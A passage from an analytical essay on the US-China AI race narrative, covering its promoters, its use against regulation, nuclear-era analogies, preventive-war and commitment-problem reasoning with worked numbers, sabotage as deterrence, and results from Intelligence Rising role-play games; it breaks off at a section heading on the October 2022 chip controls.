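The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar claim much more publicly. In November 2024 its top recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He later became a senior official in Trump's State Department.

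In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes looking for the evidence in the commission's 793-page report. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend building it, and offers no evidence that China is trying to do the same. Reuters nevertheless printed Helberg's statement unchallenged in a 300-word story that far more people would read.

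Lovely also lists technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model when it is a company. They defined AGI as AI that is as good as or better than humans, but said in the same sentence that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Taken literally, the definition leaves unclear what the new Manhattan Project would have to build.

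These mistakes are embarrassing, but they are not evidence about China's intentions. Lovely's counter-evidence was not strong either. He relied on a 2017 plan and on diplomatic statements that he admitted should be treated with caution. The missing evidence is a more serious problem, because the commission exists to study China and was asking for an enormous programme, so it had every reason to publish any evidence it had. It may have seen secret intelligence, but it could have said so without revealing the details.

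### Interested, sincere and sometimes right

A company can profit from a true claim, as vaccine makers do from accurate warnings about epidemics. If OpenAI would warn about China whether or not China was racing, its warnings are not evidence either way, and we have to look at China itself. The race story is weak because its promoters have found so little evidence of racing there.

Many promoters of the race story are sincere. Transformer accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and Rendall and colleagues think that some believe what they say while others may be exaggerating deliberately. Aschenbrenner's fund, which manages over $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres, is also what we would expect from a man who believed his own forecast, though critics usually cite it as proof of self-interest. A sincere official can still be wrong, and may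 then be harder to persuade than a lobbyist, who can change the argument when the client's interests change.

The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China because it thinks China could overtake the United States if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with companies that want to buy them. Think tanks divide in the same way. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* accepts that there is a race but blames badly communicated export controls for driving other countries away from American suppliers. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes security experts' anger that the Trump administration let Nvidia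 sell some chips to China again, even though the administration's action plan promised to win the race.

This disagreement counts against the idea of a coordinated campaign. It also shows that people use the word "race" for different contests. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". According to Transformer, his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and already disproved. Neither was telling the full race story, because a contest for market share has no point after which the loser is helpless. A voter who hears both Sacks and Amodei talk about a race could easily miss the difference.

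The story also came from outside the companies. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Vladimir Putin's September 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will lead the world as typical of the growing talk of an AI arms race. It also mentions China's July 2017 plan. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed academic and policy writing and concluded that states and policy commentators largely drive the framing, because they see AI as a technology with military uses. A guest on the podcast Computer Says Maybe blamed a shortage of expertise in Washington, which had few independent AI specialists and few people with direct experience of China. As a result, the guest said, the 2017 plan looked like proof of a long campaign for technological dominance, although Chinese officials were carrying it out unevenly.

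Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors are therefore more convincing about who promoted the race story than about who started it. Their argument also applies only to the race to AGI. Ferguson, who has no AI products to sell, thinks there are two real races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Graylin agrees that the competition is real but objects to the idea that the first to reach AGI will win for good. A reader can accept both views and still think Altman and Helberg were wrong.

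### An argument against regulation

American technology companies were citing competition with China as a reason to avoid regulation before most politicians had heard of AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has collected examples. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he was to say that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 twelve former senior security officials signed a letter warning that antitrust bills would hurt the United States in its contest with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to. In 2022 a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce made the same argument against a federal privacy law.

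Some of these arguments relied on a mistaken picture of China. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said in 2019 that Chinese companies would not be broken up. Within a few years, Chinese regulators fined Alibaba and Tencent for breaking competition rules, and Beijing passed laws on data security and data protection. Beijing's rules on public chatbots also show that Chinese companies were never free of regulation.

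The best-known case in AI is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large stakes in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them. A year later he signed a narrower law on frontier AI. The China argument may have helped to defeat SB 1047, but it wasn't the reason Newsom gave for his veto.

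The argument has since moved to Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a speaker at a Senate hearing who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and brought it into every proposal, including one to let companies train models on copyrighted works, an issue with no obvious connection to China. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China while its chief executive warned against a patchwork of state laws.

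In September 2026 several industry leaders, including Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and would continue to, and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Amodei had done as much as anyone to warn Americans about Chinese AI and still called for slower progress, so believing in a race doesn't commit a person to developing AI as fast as possible. The side that is ahead can give up part of its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner had also recommended.

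Opponents of regulation seldom say how much a rule would shorten the American lead. If the best Chinese models are seven months behind and a testing rule delays each American model by one month, the lead shrinks to six months and stays there. It might shrink by less, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have to wait for them too. A long pause could eliminate the lead. The China argument is therefore much stronger against a unilateral moratorium than against a few weeks of tests, but lobbyists have used it against both.

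It is also unclear how much the race story has changed people's minds. After years of hearing it, most Americans still tell pollsters that AI needs regulation. These polls can't separate the effect of the story from that of everything else people have heard about AI. An experiment could do so by showing the story to a random half of the participants and asking them all about the same bill. But the people whose views matter most are a few hundred legislators and officials, who rarely take part in experiments.

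### How a false belief could become true

Many critics of the race story worry less about its accuracy than about its possible effects. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School, raises this concern. One contributor, the former DeepMind policy head Verity Harding, calls the framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) recounts that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in 2018, before the current contest, that talk of a race could do harm whether or not anyone was racing.

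A belief can have this effect in a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, a state should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose that on the evidence Washington would put the chance at 70% and hold back. If the race story lowers its estimate to 60%, it races. Beijing then does better by racing too, so Washington's pessimism proves correct. In deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma, both states would have raced anyway. So anyone who blames the race story for the race assumes that both governments would otherwise have preferred mutual restraint and trusted each other enough to achieve it.

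For the United States and China, the process would have five steps:

1. American leaders come to believe that China is racing to AGI.
2. They speed up American AI, loosen rules or restrict China's access to chips.
3. Chinese leaders conclude that Washington expects AGI to decide the balance of power.
4. Beijing begins a sprint of its own.
5. Americans see the sprint and take it as proof that they were right.

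The first step has largely happened. After talking to Biden's senior staff, Axios reported in January 2025 that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the winner-takes-all view has taken hold among policymakers and most think tanks.

There is good evidence for the second step too, but American policy has been inconsistent. The US government restricted chip exports to China and put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its action plan, but it also let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

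Evidence about Chinese reactions is thinner. Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is a single remark, but it describes the change critics fear, in which the cautious side loses the argument at home. Foreign Affairs describes a wider "snowball effect", in which American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan.

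The fourth step hasn't visibly happened. China has responded to American pressure by working harder on its own chips, but has shown no sign of sprinting to AGI. Steve Hsu, an American physicist who had long predicted that China would overtake the West, offers one explanation. After meeting investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024, he reported a "quiet confidence" that China could let the Americans go first, catch up within a few years and make the money. The writer Gwern Branwen summarised Hsu's account in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, and added that this could change quickly. If an American company demonstrated a working AGI, Xi might realise that he had misjudged the situation and declare a national emergency. On this view, Beijing would react more strongly to an American success than it does to American talk of a race.

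The fifth step can happen without the fourth. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order on AI. DeepSeek was a private company funded by its owner, but people in Washington took its success as confirmation of what they already believed. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, the head of the American Edge Project said he was walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. If there were no race, someone who interpreted both Chinese progress and Chinese offers to cooperate as moves in one would find it very hard to tell.

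### The German bomb

*Are you really in a race?* (2022), by the researcher Haydn Belfield, uses two stories from the nuclear age to warn people working on AI. In both, capable and well-meaning people helped drive a race against rivals who were hardly competing.

The first began with a reasonable fear that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the best physicists in the world. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 and eventually cost about $2 billion. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme that same year, but the Americans didn't know this.

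In November 1944, an American intelligence team captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and saw how little the Germans had achieved. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose was gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany had surrendered. By then the American government had other uses for the bomb in mind, against Japan and in its dealings with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

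Branwen argues that the project's leaders should have asked what they would do after they won. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and no one found an acceptable way to use it to stop the Soviet bomb. He asks the same of those who want to race China. If the United States reached AGI a year ahead, it could attack China's AI programme, sell China the technology or simply enjoy a year of fast growth, and he doubts that advocates of racing have decided which.

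### The missile gap

In the second story, the evidence was poor from the start, and many of the people who spread the fear stood to gain from it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election, which he won.

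Satellite photographs soon showed that the missile gap favored the United States. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union actually had four, while the United States had dozens. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later recalled that the general in charge of American bombers and missiles had believed that summer that the Soviets had 1,000.

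Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, partly because of its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers in 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental missiles and the United States had 1,054. The gap imagined in 1960 had become real, though Soviet leaders also had other reasons for wanting more missiles, and American weapons were better in other ways.

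Lovely compares this with the present, noting that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned in 2024 of a "compute gap". The comparison has some merit, since the United States has far more compute than China.

In both cases the programme continued after accurate information had removed the original reason to compete. By 1944 and 1961 the programmes had budgets, staff and supporters, and politicians had found new reasons for them. Proof that China wasn't racing would likewise take an argument away from American AI companies but give them little reason to slow down, because they compete mainly with one another.

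Belfield's cases are also both false alarms, but sometimes a rival really is pursuing the same technology. When Americans argued in 1949 about whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, Soviet physicists had already been working on one for more than a year. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the United States did.

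## How fast AI progress could lead to conflict between states that do not want it

During the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some people wanted to use them before the monopoly ended. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. In the early 1960s the American government also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, but the people who discussed these attacks thought that fighting early might be the lesser evil because they expected the balance of power to be worse later, not because they wanted Soviet or Chinese land.

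A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming much stronger. Fast AI progress could tempt the United States or China to start one even if both want only security and understand each other's aims correctly, because each would have to worry about what the other might do with an overwhelming lead.

### Why a promise may not be enough

Such a lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, which requires an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". Most leads fall far short of this. A state with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in many situations, for example by destroying their power grids with a cyberweapon, but the rivals could still retaliate with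 nuclear weapons. Only a state with a "strategic monopoly", which could also take away its rivals' ability to retaliate, would have a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

A state with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could be sure of winning a confrontation with China and still have reasons to avoid one. It might lose trade, divert resources from a booming economy, or risk a few cities if some Chinese warheads survived. American leaders could well decide to leave China alone, but China's leaders would have to rely on every later president making the same decision.

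This is the commitment problem, one of Fearon's reasons why states can fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to war. In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that many such failures result from a large and rapid shift in power. The rising state can promise to treat its rival well, and may mean it, but nobody will be able to enforce the promise. The declining state knows this and may fight while it still can.

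### How fast is too fast?

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values a gain next year at 0.9 times the same gain today. Owning it forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war keeps all of it permanently, and each side loses 2 from fighting. A state with a 50% chance of winning therefore expects 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from war now.

Now suppose this state expects to be weaker next year. To keep the peace, its rival can let it have the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. Next year the rival will be stronger, and will offer only what the weaker state could then expect to get by fighting. If q is the weaker state's chance of winning next year, peace is worth at most

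1 + 0.9 × (10q − 2).

If 10q − 2 is negative, the weaker state would not fight next year, so its rival would not have to offer it anything, and peace would be worth only 1 to the weaker state.

| Chance of winning next year | Value of war next year | Most that peace can be worth | Value of war now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 2.8 | 3.52 | 3 | A bargain is possible |
| 44% | 2.4 | 3.16 | 3 | A bargain is possible |
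| 42% | 2.2 | 2.98 | 3 | The state fights |
| 30% | 1 | 1.9 | 3 | The state fights |
| 20% or less | 0 | 1 | 3 | The state fights |

The threshold is just over 42%. Below it, no offer the rival can make this year is generous enough, so the declining state attacks. Each side then expects to get 3, but each would have got 5 if they could have made a binding promise to share the prize equally.

How fast a state's chance of winning a war falls matters more than how far it falls. If the chance falls by six percentage points a year, from 50% to 20% over five years, the state never has a reason to fight, because each year its rival can offer enough to make up for the next small loss. But it does have a reason if the chance falls by eight points in a single year. This is why people who would not expect a war over ordinary economic growth worry about fast AI progress.

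Raising the cost of war to each side from 1 to 3 only lowers the threshold from about 43% to about 41%. But if war costs each side 4 or more, fighting now is worth at most 1, which the rival can match by giving up this year's prize. Even a state that expects to become completely helpless then has no reason to attack.

The declining state also does not have to be sure that it will decline. Suppose it thinks its chance of winning will either stay at 50% or fall to 20% or less. With a war cost of 2, it has a reason to attack if it puts the probability of the fall above about 26%. A government that wrongly believes its rival is close to a breakthrough could therefore start the same war as one that is right, because the decision depends on what the government believes.

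The rival can escape the problem if it can slow its own rise and prove that it has done so. It can also give the other state something that keeps its value, such as joint control over the data centres that make the rival stronger. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI could let states make binding commitments they cannot make today. In Delaney's example, the United States writes rules that forbid its AI to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build a successor without this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would bind itself so tightly. Beijing would also need some way to check that the rules were in place and that the AI would follow them.

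### Would AI shift power this quickly?

AI progress would probably have to become much faster than it is now to cause such a shift. People who expect this usually have an intelligence explosion in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Its developer makes 10,000 copies, which work day and night to design better systems. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

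A tenfold speed-up would also make a short lag much more serious. If China stayed seven months behind, the gap between the two countries' best systems would equal nearly six years of progress at the earlier pace. American developers could then use their better systems to pull further ahead.

The evidence that this will happen is mostly opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Five years would give a rival much longer to adjust than the one year in the example. So far, measured progress has been fast but steady.

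Better AI also has to become military power before it changes who would win a war. Rendall and colleagues note that Fearon, writing for RAND in 2025, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre both stress how long this can take, because even brilliant ideas must first go through procurement and production. An AI system might design a better way of detecting submarines in an afternoon, but the navy would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. Cyberweapons need much less procurement and production, so a sudden shift in power would probably appear first in cyberwarfare.

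Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that even a very large lead in AI would let the United States impose its will on China. He points out that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, though each opponent was far weaker than China. These cases show how hard it is to run another country, but they are less reassuring to a government that mainly fears being overthrown, since American forces removed the Taliban and Saddam Hussein from power within weeks. Chinese leaders could agree that the United States would never succeed in governing China and still expect to lose their positions or their lives.

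### Could a rival see it coming?

Delaney thinks AI progress could lead to a preventive war only if its pace fell within a certain range. If progress were too fast, China might not notice the danger and react in time, and if it were too slow, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. He expects the transition to take months to years, which would probably give China time to respond.

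Spying on AI companies is fairly easy. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most of them would take only an unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack. Very large data centres are also visible from space. Understanding what the spies find is harder. Delaney notes that scepticism about whether today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If the sceptics are wrong, China's spies could accurately describe an American project to leaders who don't grasp its importance.

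Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about governments in general. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Dismissing it makes preventive war less likely, but it also makes policymakers careless about losing control of AI. The danger of war would be greatest if a government that had ignored the subject for years suddenly began to take it seriously, because it would have little time to check its fears or negotiate.

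More openness would not always make both sides safer. It would prevent wars that start from false alarms, since inspectors could show a frightened government that its rival's project was less advanced than it feared. But inspectors could also reveal a real breakthrough that the government would otherwise have missed. An agreement that lets each side see the other's progress is much safer if it also limits how fast they can advance.

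### Could copying or theft close the gap?

China has less reason to attack if it expects to catch up. Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones so far, and Delaney thinks Beijing may be confident that it can follow quickly, or steal American models even after an intelligence explosion has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. Rendall and colleagues cite them among those who argue that espionage could make any lead short-lived.

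But stolen models would not close the whole gap, because the thief would still need chips to run them. The United States has about 16 times as much compute as China. If both countries used the same share of their chips, an American developer could run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher while a Chinese developer ran about 625. The Chinese copies would be just as capable, but far fewer of them would be working on the next improvement. Theft would therefore help China most if China stole models repeatedly, or if the stolen model was already good enough to protect the country.

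When an American company improves the security of its models, it protects them from criminals and terrorists, but it may also make Beijing less confident of catching up. For this reason, Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity as a measure someone might favour if they wanted each country to be able to stop the other. Few governments would accept this measure, since weak security would expose the models to everyone else too.

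### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Warnings about preventive war depend on the idea that AI could one day remove the protection that nuclear weapons give both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways it might do so:

- **Finding submarines.** Better detection could make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide.
- **Tracking mobile launchers.** AI could locate all the vehicles that carry missiles on land.
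- **Missile defence.** A much better system could shoot down whatever survived a first strike.
- **Deception.** False information could hide an attack or confuse the people who have to respond to it.

A first strike would have to work almost perfectly. If 300 Chinese warheads can reach the United States, as assumed earlier, and an American attack has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be only about 5%. With a 99.9% chance for each warhead, the chance of destroying them all would rise to 74%, still leaving a one-in-four risk of losing at least one city. Missile defence could lower the risk, but nobody could test the whole system under real conditions before relying on it.

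The defender can also take countermeasures, which Fearon thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For example, Delaney writes that operators can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, so hackers can't easily reach them. Delaney also writes that small drones might block some missiles from launching, but probably not all, and dozens of warheads could remain. Rendall and colleagues add that AI might in some ways make nuclear weapons easier to protect.

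A common reply is that people cannot predict what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues compare us to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer, correctly, that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. But if we cannot predict what superintelligence would do, we also cannot be confident that it would disarm a nuclear power, or that it would do so within a year.

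Nuclear deterrence could also become less stable even if no state could defeat it. A government that feared a disarming strike might fire sooner in a crisis, or let its commanders fire without orders. Rendall and colleagues think this could happen even if the fear were unfounded. The security dilemma creates the same problem with ordinary weapons, but here leaders would have only minutes to decide.

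### The case for expecting an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the usual assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are right, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and attacking data centres or chip factories could be a rational response. A country could race without this danger only if its rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. People who want the United States to race usually assume that China understands the stakes. The project's size would make it very difficult to hide, and if China had a good chance of winning, racing would be much less attractive.

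This argument is based on the racers' own beliefs, so it doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible. It also applies to some real proposals. Rendall and colleagues observe that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. Amodei has written of democracies using AI to gain "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read that phrase would have some reason to question how democracies would use that superiority.

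Katzke and Futerman's most important claim is that an attack could stay small. China could attack data centres with hackers, conventional missiles or, in an extreme case, a few small nuclear weapons, so it would not have to choose between accepting American dominance and starting a full nuclear war. It would have to attack before the American AI was ready, while its own nuclear weapons still deterred the United States from retaliating too harshly.

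In the worked example, suppose that a limited attack costs the attacker 1 and escalation to nuclear war would add 50. If a state that expects to become helpless thinks the attack has a 50% chance of settling the matter in its favour, it has a reason to attack if it puts the chance of escalation below 6%. At 10%, the attack's expected cost is 6, and the state does better to accept defeat. The decision therefore depends on a probability that no government knows how to estimate, and already frightened leaders might easily persuade themselves that it was low.

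Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe (at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad). They consider it most plausible when a country cannot or will not commit in advance to not using AGI for domination. They also argue that the winner of the race might not be able to dominate the loser. That seems to make preventive war less likely, since a country that can't be dominated has no need to attack, but it would reassure only governments that believed it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote Rendall and colleagues' 2026 paper, so the agreement between the two papers shouldn't count as independent support.

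A race could also lead to war even if neither country ever gained a decisive advantage. Mateusz describes an outcome in which both sides make steady progress in military AI, neither dares to strike first, and they compete through threats and wars between smaller allies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. One of those wars could then draw the United States and China into fighting each other directly, much as the Korean War did. This path to war doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

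### Reasons to doubt that either would attack

States have bombed rivals' nuclear facilities before, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive attack. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that runs chatbots, so the attacker would struggle to convince its own generals, let alone other countries, that it had acted in self-defence.

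An attack might also fail to achieve much. In the worked example, war settles the dispute for good. Bombing data centres would destroy many chips, but not the developers' knowledge or every copy of their models. The victim would start again, and its government would now treat AI as a military priority and have a reason for revenge. The attacker would suffer greatly and gain only a delay. That could still be worthwhile if it used the time to catch up or negotiate, but a delay is worth much less than the permanent victory in the example.

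Rendall and colleagues think an attack on a rival's data centres would be most likely if the rival's AI were obviously already in an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan would make an attack easier to contemplate, because the two sides might already be fighting and the data centres would be one more target.

The case for preventive war is strongest under conditions that may never occur together. Progress would have to be fast enough to shift military power within a year or so, but slow enough for the rival to see it and act. The rival would have to believe that its nuclear weapons would soon stop protecting it but would still protect it during the attack. It would also have to expect the attack to do lasting damage. All of these conditions are possible, and a frightened government might believe they hold without good evidence.

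### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of smaller attacks could prevent a large one. Schmidt and Wang had earlier warned Americans about losing to China in AI, but all three now reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that China would not sit idle while the United States built it. They predict that if any country tries to gain a strategic monopoly, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

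The attacks would become more serious by stages:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training process, so that the finished model is disappointing.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Attackers have an advantage because large data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are both already vulnerable, and want them to accept this as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences.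 They also recommend that each country build its data centres far from cities, say clearly how it would respond to specific actions, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs ordinary services.

Sabotage could partly make up for the lack of an enforceable promise. If each country can slow the other's AI progress whenever it becomes too fast, power shifts gradually and the two can keep adjusting their bargain. In the example, a rival that could limit the yearly shift to six points would have no reason to start a war.

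However, mutual assured destruction was simpler, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation comes only after it. Sabotage has to come before an AI project becomes dangerous, and nobody agrees on when that is. A country could add chips and train larger models gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what a plane would have to do before NATO shot it down, but it would probably send more planes if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

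Another weakness of secret sabotage is that it can look like an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs good cover. But a company whose model failed by accident might blame China, and real sabotage that went unnoticed would not deter anyone. The threat works best when both sides know who did what, but open attacks are also the most likely to provoke retaliation.

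Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given that the ones before it are true:

| Claim | His estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

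Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage restrains the United States. It also gives about a 17% chance that China carries out serious attacks and the United States refuses to back down, though this need not mean all-out war. On Delaney's numbers, sabotage is somewhat more likely to succeed than to start a dangerous confrontation. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and the comparison is sensitive to them. If the chance that the United States backs down were 40% instead of 60%, confrontation would be more likely than success.

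China would also have to restrain itself. Delaney thinks Washington would be much more willing to accept a slowdown if Beijing limited its own AI development, and would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own. Mutual sabotage needs shared limits and inspections to work safely, and a country that accepted those would already have agreed to most of what a treaty would contain.

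### What happened in the Intelligence Rising games

Nobody can observe how governments would behave near the end of a race to superintelligence, but some researchers have asked people to act it out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Three facilitators ran these games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play.

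Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and the others played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covered two years. Every team chose up to two policy actions, which could be almost anything the players thought of, and decided how to use its AI researchers. The teams chose at the same time and could keep some decisions secret. AI progress followed a fixed set of steps that ended in AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. The facilitator decided what each action achieved, often by rolling dice, and usually rolled again at the end to determine whether the final AI was safe.

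In "quite a few games" (the paper gives no count), the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attackers were usually a government and its country's companies acting together. They often began with a cyber operation to halt or steal the leader's research, though some used military force, and a few games included nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to control its chip factories. The invasions slowed American companies but did not stop AI progress.

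The losing side attacked mainly because it expected the winner's AI to end its independence. Without an earlier agreement on what the winner would leave alone, the players felt justified in taking enormous risks. This closely matches the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. Some teams also attacked because the leading companies had neglected safety and might lose control of what they were building.

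Talks between the teams in the last turns usually failed because there was too little time. In the few games where the teams did agree to slow down or to develop the final AI together, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity cheated. The games left the facilitators more worried about war. They now think a good outcome depends on guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments well before anyone is about to win.

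The game's rules may explain some of these results. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and every team knew that transformative AI was possible. The game also ended soon after someone built it, so a team about to lose had no later turns to protect, whereas a real government would have to live with the consequences of a war.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The three facilitators designed the game, decided what happened in it, and helped write the paper about it. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, and many already worked on AI or worried about its dangers. They were often more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, so China's moves in the games show how Westerners imagine Beijing would behave.

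Role-play is still useful for finding problems that a plan has overlooked, such as how easily a team could cheat on an agreement without inspections. But it cannot show how likely a war is. Even if the facilitators had counted every attack, the total would mostly reflect how often people attack when they are losing a game and nobody can get hurt.

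## How each side has responded to the other's restrictions and offers

Since October 2022, Washington and Beijing have restricted each other's supplies, lifted some of the restrictions and made each other offers. The record is short, but we can also use it to test each explanation of the rivalry by comparing its predictions with how the two governments responded.

Officials had several motives for most of these moves, which makes the moves a less clear test of whether the rivalry is a real conflict of interest or a product of perceived racing. The same ministers negotiate over soybeans, tariffs and chips, often in the same week, so one side may concede on chips simply to get a shipment of minerals. There are also only about ten episodes, so misreading one can change the conclusion.

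### The chip controls of October 2022

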